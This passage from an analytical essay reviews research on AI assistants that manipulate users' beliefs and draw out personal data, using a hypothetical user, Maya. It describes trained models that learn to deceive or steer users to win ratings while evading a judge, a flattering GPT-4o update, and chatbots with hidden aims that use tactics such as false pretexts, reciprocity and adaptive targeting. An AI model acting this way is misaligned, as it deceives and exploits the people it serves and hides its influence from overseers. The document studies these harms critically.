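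In the booking case, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to put users off the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is harder for a judge to catch than a false statement about a booking, because a doubt about the weather looks like ordinary helpfulness. Users still gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model still gained by steering the conversation away from it.

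Developers of Maya's assistant could have the same problem. If they vetoed every conversation in which it misled her about the risks of sharing, they would penalise version B but not a joke mocking people who tape over their webcams.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often supported deceiving her for her supposed benefit, although the researchers had not used such reasoning in training. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what we already want to do. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer, so these passages are weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

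### A flattering update and 1.5 million conversations

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become conspicuously flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later named a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it fits the direction of the simulated results, and it involved real users and a company that wasn't trying to demonstrate a problem.

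Users noticed the flattery in that update, but finding out how often assistants influence people in less obvious ways requires looking through ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the others at the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. Language models sorted and summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale.

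The study looks for "disempowerment", which occurs when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. They looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

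| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

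The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. These shares are small, but they can amount to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's sense of reality, if the same rate applied.

The risk also varied by topic and user. Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations and posed very little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness, a category that would include Maya's questions about sleep. Such potential was more common among users who were in distress, strongly attached to the assistant, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority.

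In most of these conversations, users came looking for confirmation and the assistant gave it, rather than pursuing a plan of its own. It most often distorted users' sense of reality by endorsing beliefs they already held, and rarely by outright invention. Some users suspected that neighbours or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the assistant treated coincidences as proof. Others asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner. Some sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

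It is hard to say how much of this is influence as defined in Carroll and colleagues' formal model, which compares a user with how she would have turned out otherwise. Someone who already believes her neighbours are spying on her might have become surer of it without an assistant, and the study has no comparison group of similar people who used a different assistant or none. It does record what the assistant said and, in some cases, what users reported doing next.

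The researchers also looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the same time, but the rise was spread over several months, so a new model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

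Other explanations are less alarming. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer basic mistakes, people would also have complained about them less, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the remaining complaints. Sharma and colleagues rightly decline to choose between these explanations, given this kind of data.

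### What the ratings would teach

The study's most important finding for training is that, in the same set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and across subjects.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They fell well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements they later disowned, largely because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. A person who has accepted a conspiracy theory doesn't feel deceived, and may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

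Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of conversations in which the assistant writes their personal messages for them. Training the model to imitate well-rated conversations and avoid badly rated ones will lead it to write more such messages. If a user later falls out with her sister over one of them, she may never return to change her rating. The training data therefore mainly captures harm that users notice and come back to report. This training would discourage advice that users say they regret, but it could still reward the assistant for changing their beliefs in ways they don't notice.

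Maya is in the same position at the end of version E. She has no regrets, and a grateful thumbs-up from her would count in favour of whatever led her there.

We don't know whether the distorting replies caused the higher ratings, because nobody offered the same user a different reply. People who ask for personal advice may give higher ratings in general, and might have rated a more careful answer just as highly.

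Developers also don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a model that scores replies during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger groups. If it had favoured or penalised disempowering replies, their share of its choices would have risen or fallen as the groups grew, but the share hardly changed. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither added to the problem, as raw ratings might, nor corrected it.

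### Whether people choose differently

None of this shows how far an assistant can move a person who wasn't already leaning towards a particular choice. To measure that, researchers need to assign people to different assistants at random. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, with 233 adults recruited through the Chinese platform WeChat and Prolific. Each participant read three short situations, either about a purchase (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine, a shop for clothes) or about an emotional difficulty (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend, criticism at work). Each situation came with four options, one of which was clearly best for the person described. Participants rated all four from one to ten, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

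All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a short profile of the participant's personality. One had instructions to help. Another had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

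The researchers treated each participant's highest-rated option as their choice. The table gives the share of cases in which that choice changed for the worse or for the better. Moving from one harmful option to another counts as a change for the worse.

| Situation and change | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
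| Purchase, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional difficulty, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional difficulty, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the study's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases, but the pattern is the same. Many people also changed for the worse with the helpful assistant, so the hidden aim doesn't account for the whole 61.4%. The difference, about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional difficulties, is a better estimate of what the hidden aim added. On Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, these differences are 0.64 to 0.68, which is conventionally between medium and large.

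Each participant contributed three results, and the study's simplest statistical tests treat these as coming from three different people, which makes the evidence look more precise than it is. But Sabour and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and the effect of the hidden aim remained strong in both kinds of situation.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose. An operator who wants to steer users may therefore need only a capable model and a sentence of instructions, not expertise in psychology. When the researchers asked for general impressions of the conversations about purchases, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list. For conversations about emotional difficulties, fewer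 than one in ten did so in either group. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Large majorities in every group still called their assistant helpful.

Participants in the study didn't buy anything or have to live with their decisions. They judged on behalf of an imagined person whose budget and needs were shown on the screen, and the products had no brand names that might have appealed to participants' own tastes. A participant who comes to favour a tracker that exceeds the stated budget has most likely misjudged what suits that person. This is closer to a changed belief than to a new preference of her own, and closer to version B than to version E. The emotional situations come a little closer to values, since people have settled ways of handling a quarrel, and participants more often kept to the best option in those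 situations.

The researchers also excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, to protect them from distress. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study has no data on the people a targeting model would be most likely to single out.

### How far beliefs move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* directly measured the beliefs of 1,035 participants who talked to AI assistants, some of which had hidden aims. Each participant picked a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, then rated it again after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o. For example, someone who asked whether companies can be trusted with their data rated the statement that companies generally act in users' best interests. Some of the assistants also used a profile of the participant, and two control groups talked to an assistant with no hidden aim.

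Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction across everyone in the study, including the control groups. Some of that movement must come from people placing a slider a little differently the second time. The median change was close to zero, so a minority with large changes accounts for much of the average. Relative to how much such changes vary, the effect was small (Cohen's *d* of 0.148, where 0.2 is conventionally called small). A repeat with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same figures.

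Participants whose assistant had a hidden harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief as those whose assistant had no such aim, although most individual changes were modest.

These effects look weaker than those Sabour and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that people are easier to sway on questions that are new to them. Most have thought a little about whether companies deserve their trust or whether overwork is worthwhile, but nobody has a settled opinion about an unnamed fitness tracker. The instructions also differed. Sabour and colleagues' scheme promised points for a specified harmful choice, which left little doubt about what the assistant should do.

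The study also tested whether software that detects manipulation can identify which conversations changed people's beliefs. The researchers applied four existing detection methods to all 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far each participant's belief had moved. Only a general rating of how persuasive the assistant had been was related to the change, and its correlation was just 0.137, where 1 would be a perfect match. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still off by about 15 points on average.

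A conversation full of manipulative phrases can evidently leave the reader unmoved, and even a mild remark can have a large effect. Sharma and colleagues also rated transcripts in their study of usage data, so their figures for potential harm are not a count of people who changed, even though their categories cover more than wording.

### The missing evidence on lasting preferences

None of these studies followed the same people for weeks. Sabour and colleagues took their last ratings straight after the conversation, as did *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which lists the durability of its effects as an open question. That paper cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Changes in belief can therefore outlast the conversation, at least when the assistant argues for something true. It is unclear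 whether changes in what people want can last as well.

Both experiments could have separated changes in belief from changes in preference by asking participants for a third rating at the end, after the researchers had told them about the hidden aims. Sabour and colleagues also explained at that point which options were best and why. Going back to the best option would have shown that a participant had been misled, while still liking the harmful option better after understanding the explanation would have been the first sign of a changed preference. *The Hidden Puppet Master* asked participants at that stage whether the hidden aim was morally wrong, but did not ask them to rate the original statement again.

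Usage data have the opposite weakness. The conversations are real, but the clearest sign of harm is a user's regret, which she has to express before the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found no case of distorted value judgements in their December sample, but they warn against taking this as reassurance. A person can lose touch with her own values over years and recognise it only much later, if at all. The method would identify Maya's case in version D if she came back annoyed at having given in, but would miss it in version E, where she is content.

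A proper test of version E would randomly assign people to one of two assistants that give equally good advice about sleep, only one of which plays down privacy. After some weeks, researchers would offer everyone the chance to share data with an unrelated app. They would then explain what the assistant had been doing and ask again a month later. If the people whose assistant played down privacy shared more both times, their preferences would have changed and stayed changed after they stopped using the assistant and learned what it had done.

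Such a trial is hard to run fairly, because telling participants its purpose would put them on guard, while hiding it would expose them without their knowledge to influence that might wrong them. A company could instead compare how users of different versions of its assistant change over time, but it would have to link each person's conversations across months. Sharma and colleagues could not do this, because privacy restrictions confined them to single conversations and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. These protections for users like Maya also make it harder to find out whether an assistant has changed them.

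## How an assistant can make users readier to share private data

Disclosure is easier to study than most kinds of influence, because researchers can record what people share as well as the opinions they report. Two recent trials did this with chatbots built to collect personal information. Both observed each person in a single sitting, so neither reproduces version E, but they come fairly close to versions B and C.

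### Why data are worth having

A user's data can raise an assistant's score by improving its help. If Maya's calendar shows an early train every Tuesday, the assistant can advise her to stop work earlier on Mondays. She may then sleep better and rate the assistant more highly. Relaxed Maya valued data-based service above plain service for reasons like this.

An assistant can also use Maya's data to please her without helping her. If her messages show that she resents criticism, it could leave out the advice to stop writing to friends at one in the morning. She would then rate the assistant more highly but sleep no better. The data may also be valuable to the operator regardless of what happens to Maya, as when an advertiser pays for location records. If the operator instructs the assistant to collect those records, disclosure becomes a goal in itself. In both trials, the researchers played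 the part of that operator.

### Four ways of asking

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built twelve chatbots by giving each of three freely available models four different sets of instructions. One model was Mistral 7B and the others were a small and a large version of Llama 3. The instructions produced four kinds of chatbot:

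- The benign chatbot simply conversed, with no instruction to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted whatever the user felt and assured her of confidentiality.

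The researchers recruited adults through Prolific who had used AI chatbots before, and told them only that the study was about their experience of talking to one. Each participant talked to a randomly assigned chatbot about anything they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's purpose and offered to remove people's data. They excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, because they had failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or given the same answer throughout. That left 502 participants, with 40 to 45 for each chatbot.

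Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's own coding of 60 conversations.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, about level with user-benefit | High | 40% |
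| User-benefit | Most, about level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lowest of the three that sought data | 10% |

The paper's abstract describes the social strategy as the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes how participants responded to the chatbot as well as how much they disclosed. The reciprocal chatbot, which used this strategy, collected significantly fewer details than the direct and user-benefit ones. But participants trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot, thought its questions about as relevant and justified, and were no more likely to report giving it false information. An operator would therefore choose it over the other two to get true answers from people who would come back, but not to collect the most details.

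Zhan and colleagues checked participants' self-reports about false data by comparing what they had told the chatbot with the details Prolific held about them. Of the 41 participants who admitted giving false data and could be checked, 40 had done so. Of the 20 who claimed to have been truthful, 17 had been. Many had concealed from the chatbot something they had already told Prolific, so they were reacting to the chatbot rather than hiding the fact from everyone.

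All three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal details about equally often, so the differences between them probably come from how they asked. The benign chatbot seldom asked. Its very low count reflects the lack of both questions and pressure, since even people who would willingly give their age have no reason to mention it unprompted. A better comparison, which the trial didn't include, would be an assistant like the one in version A, which asks for the same details, explains what they are for and accepts a refusal.

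Participants' comments help explain why the chatbots' manner mattered. They expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One person who wanted help with changing jobs expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. Another had been talking about brothers and sisters and found it odd when the chatbot suddenly asked for their contact details. The reciprocal chatbot's questions followed more naturally from what the person had just said, and nobody reported discomfort with it. However, a few participants found its stories inauthentic, and one told the chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was just an AI.

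The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal approach produced the effect, because the chatbot combined sympathy, stories, well-timed questions and promises of confidentiality. It also tests version C only partly, because Maya's assistant offers confidences of its own, whereas this chatbot told stories about other people.

The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit chatbot, which stated or provided a benefit, would collect the most personal data, but it collected no more than the direct one. This may be because the direct chatbot often answered people's questions before asking its own, although nobody had told it to.

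Persistent requests also seem to increase how much users share. Mistral 7B's requests tended to stop after the first two or three exchanges, and it collected the least data. The large Llama model collected significantly more than either of the smaller models, often through several questions at once. Participants noticed that it requested a lot of data, but they didn't trust it less or think it riskier. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated requests, because the models also differed in conversational ability.

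People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The software counted each detail as one item, so a hobby counted the same as a diagnosis. The totals therefore measure how many details people shared, and only roughly how much privacy they gave up.

### A web form and a factor of 12.5

To test whether people would have given the same details to anything that asked, Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and showed them a web form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. The form offered a more personalised experience in return for optional details such as age, income and religion, and had one button for providing data and another for continuing without. Only 12 people (24%) provided any, whereas 93% disclosed something to the reciprocal chatbot running on the large Llama model and 97.5% to the user-benefit chatbot on the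 same model.

The answers also differed in quality. The three people who completed every field of the form all gave false information. One used its open text box only to say that they liked country music. A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up describing how the couple had met at sixteen and how the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

The gap is large enough that conversation probably does draw out more than a form, but its exact size means little. The researchers chose the two most successful chatbots for the comparison and recruited the form group separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot or the form. The form also made refusing easy and came before the user had received any help. Zhan and colleagues also compare the 6% of people who completed the whole form with the more than 80% of questions that people answered in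 conversation. These are different measures, because partial responses count toward the second figure but not the first.

King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) claims that malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but doesn't explain the calculation. The number doesn't appear in the text of the paper or in the conference slides by Zhan and colleagues. It may be a ratio between two groups' averages, but such a ratio is unstable when one average is close to zero. If people gave a benign chatbot 0.4 details on average and a malicious one 5, the ratio would be 12.5. If the benign average were 0.8, the ratio would fall to 6.25, though the absolute difference would barely change. The paper supports the claim that the data-seeking chatbots collected significantly more personal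 information, but the multiplier is not a reliable measure of how much more.

### A chatbot that adapts to the user

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that changed its approach during the conversation, unlike Zhan and colleagues' chatbots, which used the same approach with everyone. After each message, a language model estimated how willing the user was to disclose and how precise her answers were. The program then chose among four approaches: leading gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one, making a wrong assumption that she would want to correct, mentioning what other people do, or giving a misleading reason for the request. Finally, it revised the reply to make the request less noticeable.

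The researchers recruited 84 people through WeChat groups in China, most of them students, with an average age of about 24. Each held nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. Some talked to the adaptive chatbot, some to one that chose among the four approaches at random, and others to one that kept to a single approach. A baseline chatbot used none of the four but still made disguised requests for data. In half of the study the chatbots sought a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, and in the other half they sought anything personal.

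When the chatbots had a particular target, the adaptive one obtained it in 73.3% of conversations. The rate was 63.3% for the misleading approach used on its own, 56.8% for random choice and between 46.2% and 53.5% for the other three. The study's headline result, that the strategies raised success by 205.4%, compares their average of 61.7% with a baseline of 20.2%. But the same paragraph also puts the baseline at 32.7%, which would make the increase about 89%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

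Targeting mattered most for sensitive details. Chatbots that sought information used to verify identity obtained it in 43.7% of conversations, while those with no particular target never obtained any. One student who was struggling to revise gave a phone number in return for study reminders. In another conversation, a user refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot dropped the request. A fixed rule may protect people better than weighing each request separately, although two conversations can't establish this.

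The evidence has several weaknesses. The study tested seven versions of the chatbot with two kinds of aim, so if the fourteen groups were equal, each had only six people. The researchers counted details without checking whether they were true. Participants said afterwards that they had been honest, but Zhan and colleagues' results show how much false data people can give such chatbots. Zhang and colleagues also report that small models did as well as large ones. But the small models only planned the conversation, while GPT-4o wrote every reply, so the result doesn't show that a small model could do the whole job.

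They also conclude that users did not detect the manipulation. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from ratings of trust, satisfaction and effort, and from general comments. When the adaptive chatbot had a particular target, its trust and satisfaction ratings were not significantly lower than the baseline's. When it had no particular target, those ratings were significantly higher. Many participants thought its questions were necessary for good advice, and one found it hard to refuse the chatbot because it seemed so enthusiastic.

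A person can suspect that a chatbot is trying to get information out of them and still find it useful, so asking people directly whether they suspected this would have been more informative. The baseline chatbot was also covertly seeking data. The four approaches matched its ratings, which shows that they didn't put people off any more than the baseline did, but not that people would trust such an assistant as much as an honest one.

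### Why privacy choices are easy to move

In their 2015 review, *Privacy and Human Behavior in the Age of Information*, Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein argued that people are often unsure what will happen to their data and how much they would mind. People therefore take cues from the context, so whoever designs the context can influence what they share.

Maya can't judge the value of a year of her location records the way she can compare the prices of two mattresses, because she doesn't know who might see the records or what somebody could infer from them. If sharing is already switched on, as in version D, she may take this as a sign that most people share and come to no harm. If the assistant is warm and asks at a natural moment, the request may feel like part of an ordinary conversation.

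In an experiment, Acquisti, Loewenstein and Leslie John gave some shoppers an anonymous gift card and others a card worth two dollars more that linked purchases to their names, then let them swap. Shoppers who started with the anonymous card were far more likely to end up with it than those who started with the other card. Everyone faced the same trade-off between two dollars and anonymity, so their choices depended heavily on which card they already had.

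Another mechanism is reciprocity. When someone tells us something personal, we usually feel that we should offer something in return. In experiments published in 2000, Youngme Moon found that people do this with computers too. Before asking a personal question, her computer told participants something about itself, such as that it sometimes crashed at inconvenient moments. They revealed more than people who got the question alone, and also revealed more when the questions moved gradually from the impersonal to the intimate. This happened even though the computer had disclosed almost nothing personal and participants knew that it was a computer. Knowing that an assistant has no feelings may therefore not protect Maya in version C from this effect.

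A person's general attitude to privacy is also a poor guide to what she will share in a particular case. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers that 1,000 people in five earlier studies gave about sharing data with AI systems. The models used each person's background, experience with technology and stated concern about privacy. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and stated concern alone was often not the most useful predictor. The study doesn't compare what people said with what they did, and some of the errors may come from the models rather than the information they were given. The results still suggest that an assistant should not guess from a profile what Maya would allow.

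People do have real preferences about privacy. A man who tells his doctor about his drinking but keeps it from his employer isn't being inconsistent, because he cares who knows. The difficulty arises when people respond to things that don't affect what will happen to the data, such as which option came first or how friendly the request sounded.

### Memory, accounts and devices

Commercial assistants don't have to draw out every detail in conversation, because they can also get standing access to data. They do so in several ways:

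- Memory carries information from one conversation into the next. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations. Google announced a similar feature for its assistant, Gemini, that August and switched it on by default. Users of both can turn it off.
- For a mailbox or calendar held by another company, the assistant usually sends the user to that company's permission screen, which lists the kinds of access it wants.
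- For location, the microphone or photographs, the phone's operating system asks the user, often with a choice to allow access only while the app is open.

Unlike the requests in the trials, a permission screen names the recipient and the type of data, and has a button for refusing. But the access usually lasts until the user withdraws it, so one tap can release more data than an hour of questions would. The screen's wording also doesn't change what led up to it. In version E, Maya might reach a neutrally worded screen after weeks of jokes about people who worry too much.

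According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million custom chatbots, some of which can pass what users type to outside services. They cite research showing that third parties can collect conversations this way, and that OpenAI has struggled to enforce its privacy rules in the store. In their own trial, participants were about as willing to share the same details with ChatGPT as with the chatbot they had just used.

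### How data make further influence easier

Once an assistant has some of a user's data, it can use that data to obtain more. Suppose Maya is exhausted on half her evenings, and agrees to 30% of requests for data on those evenings but only 10% on the others. An assistant that asks on random evenings succeeds 20% of the time. If it has access to her calendar, it can ask only after long days and succeed 30% of the time. If she then gives it access to her messages, it can also learn which reasons she finds hard to refuse.

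*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes this kind of loop in general terms. An assistant can ask a question and use the answer to shape its next reply. It can also infer, from ordinary text, private attributes that the user never meant to reveal. Memory lets it do this over time and, because people use one assistant for many purposes, across different parts of their lives. For example, something Maya says about her sleep could affect how the assistant presents a loan or a holiday.

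The position paper presents the loop as a hypothesis and notes that the studies it cites don't establish all of it. One of those studies found that GPT-4 was highly persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, but didn't isolate the effect of that information.

Zhang and colleagues' trial provides a more direct comparison, although they don't present it that way. Their random and adaptive chatbots chose from the same four approaches, but only the adaptive one based its choice on an estimate of the user's state. It succeeded more often, so information about the user seems to have made the influence more effective, even when that information came only from the conversation. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating, and no trial has yet tested whether the extra data help a chatbot obtain still more.

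The loop can also benefit the user. An assistant with a record of Maya's refusal can stop asking, and one with information that she is exhausted can wait until the weekend to ask. How an assistant uses this information depends on its objective.

### What a user loses when data move

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why Maya can lose privacy even if nobody steals or publishes her data. The theory holds that privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in confidence about her insomnia to get treatment. If the doctor tells her employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information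 is the same and she shared it with the doctor willingly.

The same applies to Maya's late-night messages. A friend wrote to her about a divorce on the understanding that Maya would keep it to herself. The message becomes health data when the assistant reads it to find out when Maya was awake, and commercial data if the operator then uses it to choose advertisements. At each step, Maya and her friend, who never used the assistant, lose some control over what the information is used for. The participant who described a mother's opposition to the wedding also disclosed something about the mother.

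This helps to distinguish the versions of Maya's case. Taking her location data to plan her evenings may fit the norms of asking for advice about sleep. Giving the same data to an advertiser would not, however freely she shared it. Both trials report the number of details disclosed, which doesn't show this difference.

The theory is harder to apply where a setting has no settled norms. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat, but only a few years to decide what information an assistant may carry from a conversation about sleep to one about shopping. Existing norms can also be too strict or too lax. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, such as health in medicine, and whether it respects wider moral and political values. That still requires a judgement about what an assistant is for. Assistants that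 make many people relaxed about sharing could also change the norms, so that people come to accept flows they once considered breaches.

### A new preference or new circumstances

Someone may disclose more to one chatbot than to another because she misjudged the risk, gave in to be polite, or never minded sharing and only needed to be asked. In those cases her preference has not changed. She may also disclose more because she now cares less about privacy, as Maya does at the end of version E.

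The trial results favour the explanations in which users' preference for privacy stays the same. People who gave the direct chatbot a false name were still protecting their privacy, so a higher count of details doesn't show that they cared less about it. Zhan and colleagues also asked everyone about their general privacy concerns and found no significant differences between the groups. They treat this as a check that the groups were alike, but they asked after the conversation, so the result is also some evidence that a short talk with a data-seeking chatbot didn't change people's general attitudes. A small change, or one confined to that chatbot, could have gone undetected.

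Zhang and colleagues report that no participant asked for their data to be deleted after learning the study's purpose. Participants may still have minded sharing it, since deletion would only have removed the details from a university's records. They might have decided differently if a company had held the data.

Researchers could adapt the test proposed for version E to trials like these. After explaining the trial fully to participants, they could offer to delete the data with a single tap. A week later, they could make an unrelated request and compare participants' answers with those of people who had never used the chatbot.

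| Why she shared | Offer to delete | Neutral request a week later |
|---|---|---|
| She misjudged the risk | Accepts | Shares no more than the comparison group |
| She was being polite or was worn down | Accepts | Shares no more than the comparison group |
| She only needed someone to ask | Declines | Shares about as much as the comparison group |
| She now cares less about privacy | Declines | Shares more than the comparison group |

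The offer to delete would show which participants regret sharing, and the later request would show whether a preference is new or was there all along. The results would be less tidy than this, since one person can have several reasons. To distinguish a misjudged risk from politeness, the researchers would also have to ask participants beforehand what they thought would happen to the data. A week is also too short to detect a preference that changes slowly through habit. These results can help in judging whether her permission is valid, but they can't settle it.

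### When caution costs the user

An assistant that gets people to share more isn't necessarily harming them, because some people are more cautious than their own aims warrant. If Maya refuses to mention a medicine that keeps people awake, the assistant may miss the cause of her poor sleep, and she may spend months changing her pillows instead. The people who gave the direct chatbot false details may likewise have received advice that didn't fit them. The uncertainty that Acquisti and his co-authors describe can lead people to share too little as well as too much, since someone who can't estimate a risk may exaggerate it.

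Many people find it hard to talk about drinking, debt or sex, and a warm, sympathetic assistant may enable them to ask for help they have long wanted. A rule that assistants must never encourage disclosure would deprive these users of that benefit. It would also stop the assistant in version A from telling Maya what her calendar could add.

Even so, this argument supports sharing only what the task requires. Maya can say, without sharing her calendar, that she usually goes to bed at one and gets up at six, and she can name a medicine without uploading her medical records. Similarly, participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial welcomed questions relevant to their problem but resented being asked for their name and age.

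Neither trial measured whether people got better advice when they shared more, so we don't know how much users lose by withholding data. To find out, a developer could have an assistant advise consenting volunteers twice, once using their calendar and location and once using only what they had typed. Sleep specialists could then rate the two sets of advice without knowing which was which.

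## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion

In the trials of data-seeking chatbots, how much people shared depended on how the chatbot asked, but this doesn't show which ways of asking were wrong. We need a test for manipulation to sort versions A to E of Maya's case.

Influence can fall between coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option, and legitimate persuasion without being manipulation, according to the philosopher Michael Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024). A candidate who dresses up for a job interview neither argues with the interviewer nor forces him to do anything, yet she doesn't seem to be manipulating him. Philosophers have therefore looked for a more specific feature that makes influence manipulative. Four of their proposals bear closely on assistants, though each has difficulty accounting for some case.

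### Influence the user cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They argue mainly that manipulation undermines autonomy. Someone who sees an attempt to influence her can discount or resist it, but if she can't see it, she takes a decision to be her own when somebody else has partly made it. The definition also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open, since even a threat only works if the person threatened knows about it.

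But some manipulation is open too. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels, though she can clearly see what he is doing. In a case of Klenk's own, Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

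Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest a reply for defenders of the hidden-influence account. Someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. This doesn't fit Janice well. Her father didn't coerce her, because he left her free to travel, and it is odd to say he persuaded her when he only made her feel bad.

Klenk also objects, without relying on our reactions to examples, that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think of him in the more expensive model. If the buyer sees through this, the account implies that no manipulation took place, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. The account also suggests that victims who could have noticed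 are partly at fault, and that the remedy is to educate them. A defender could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough for manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't make this reply, and it wouldn't help with the case of Janice's father, who hides nothing.

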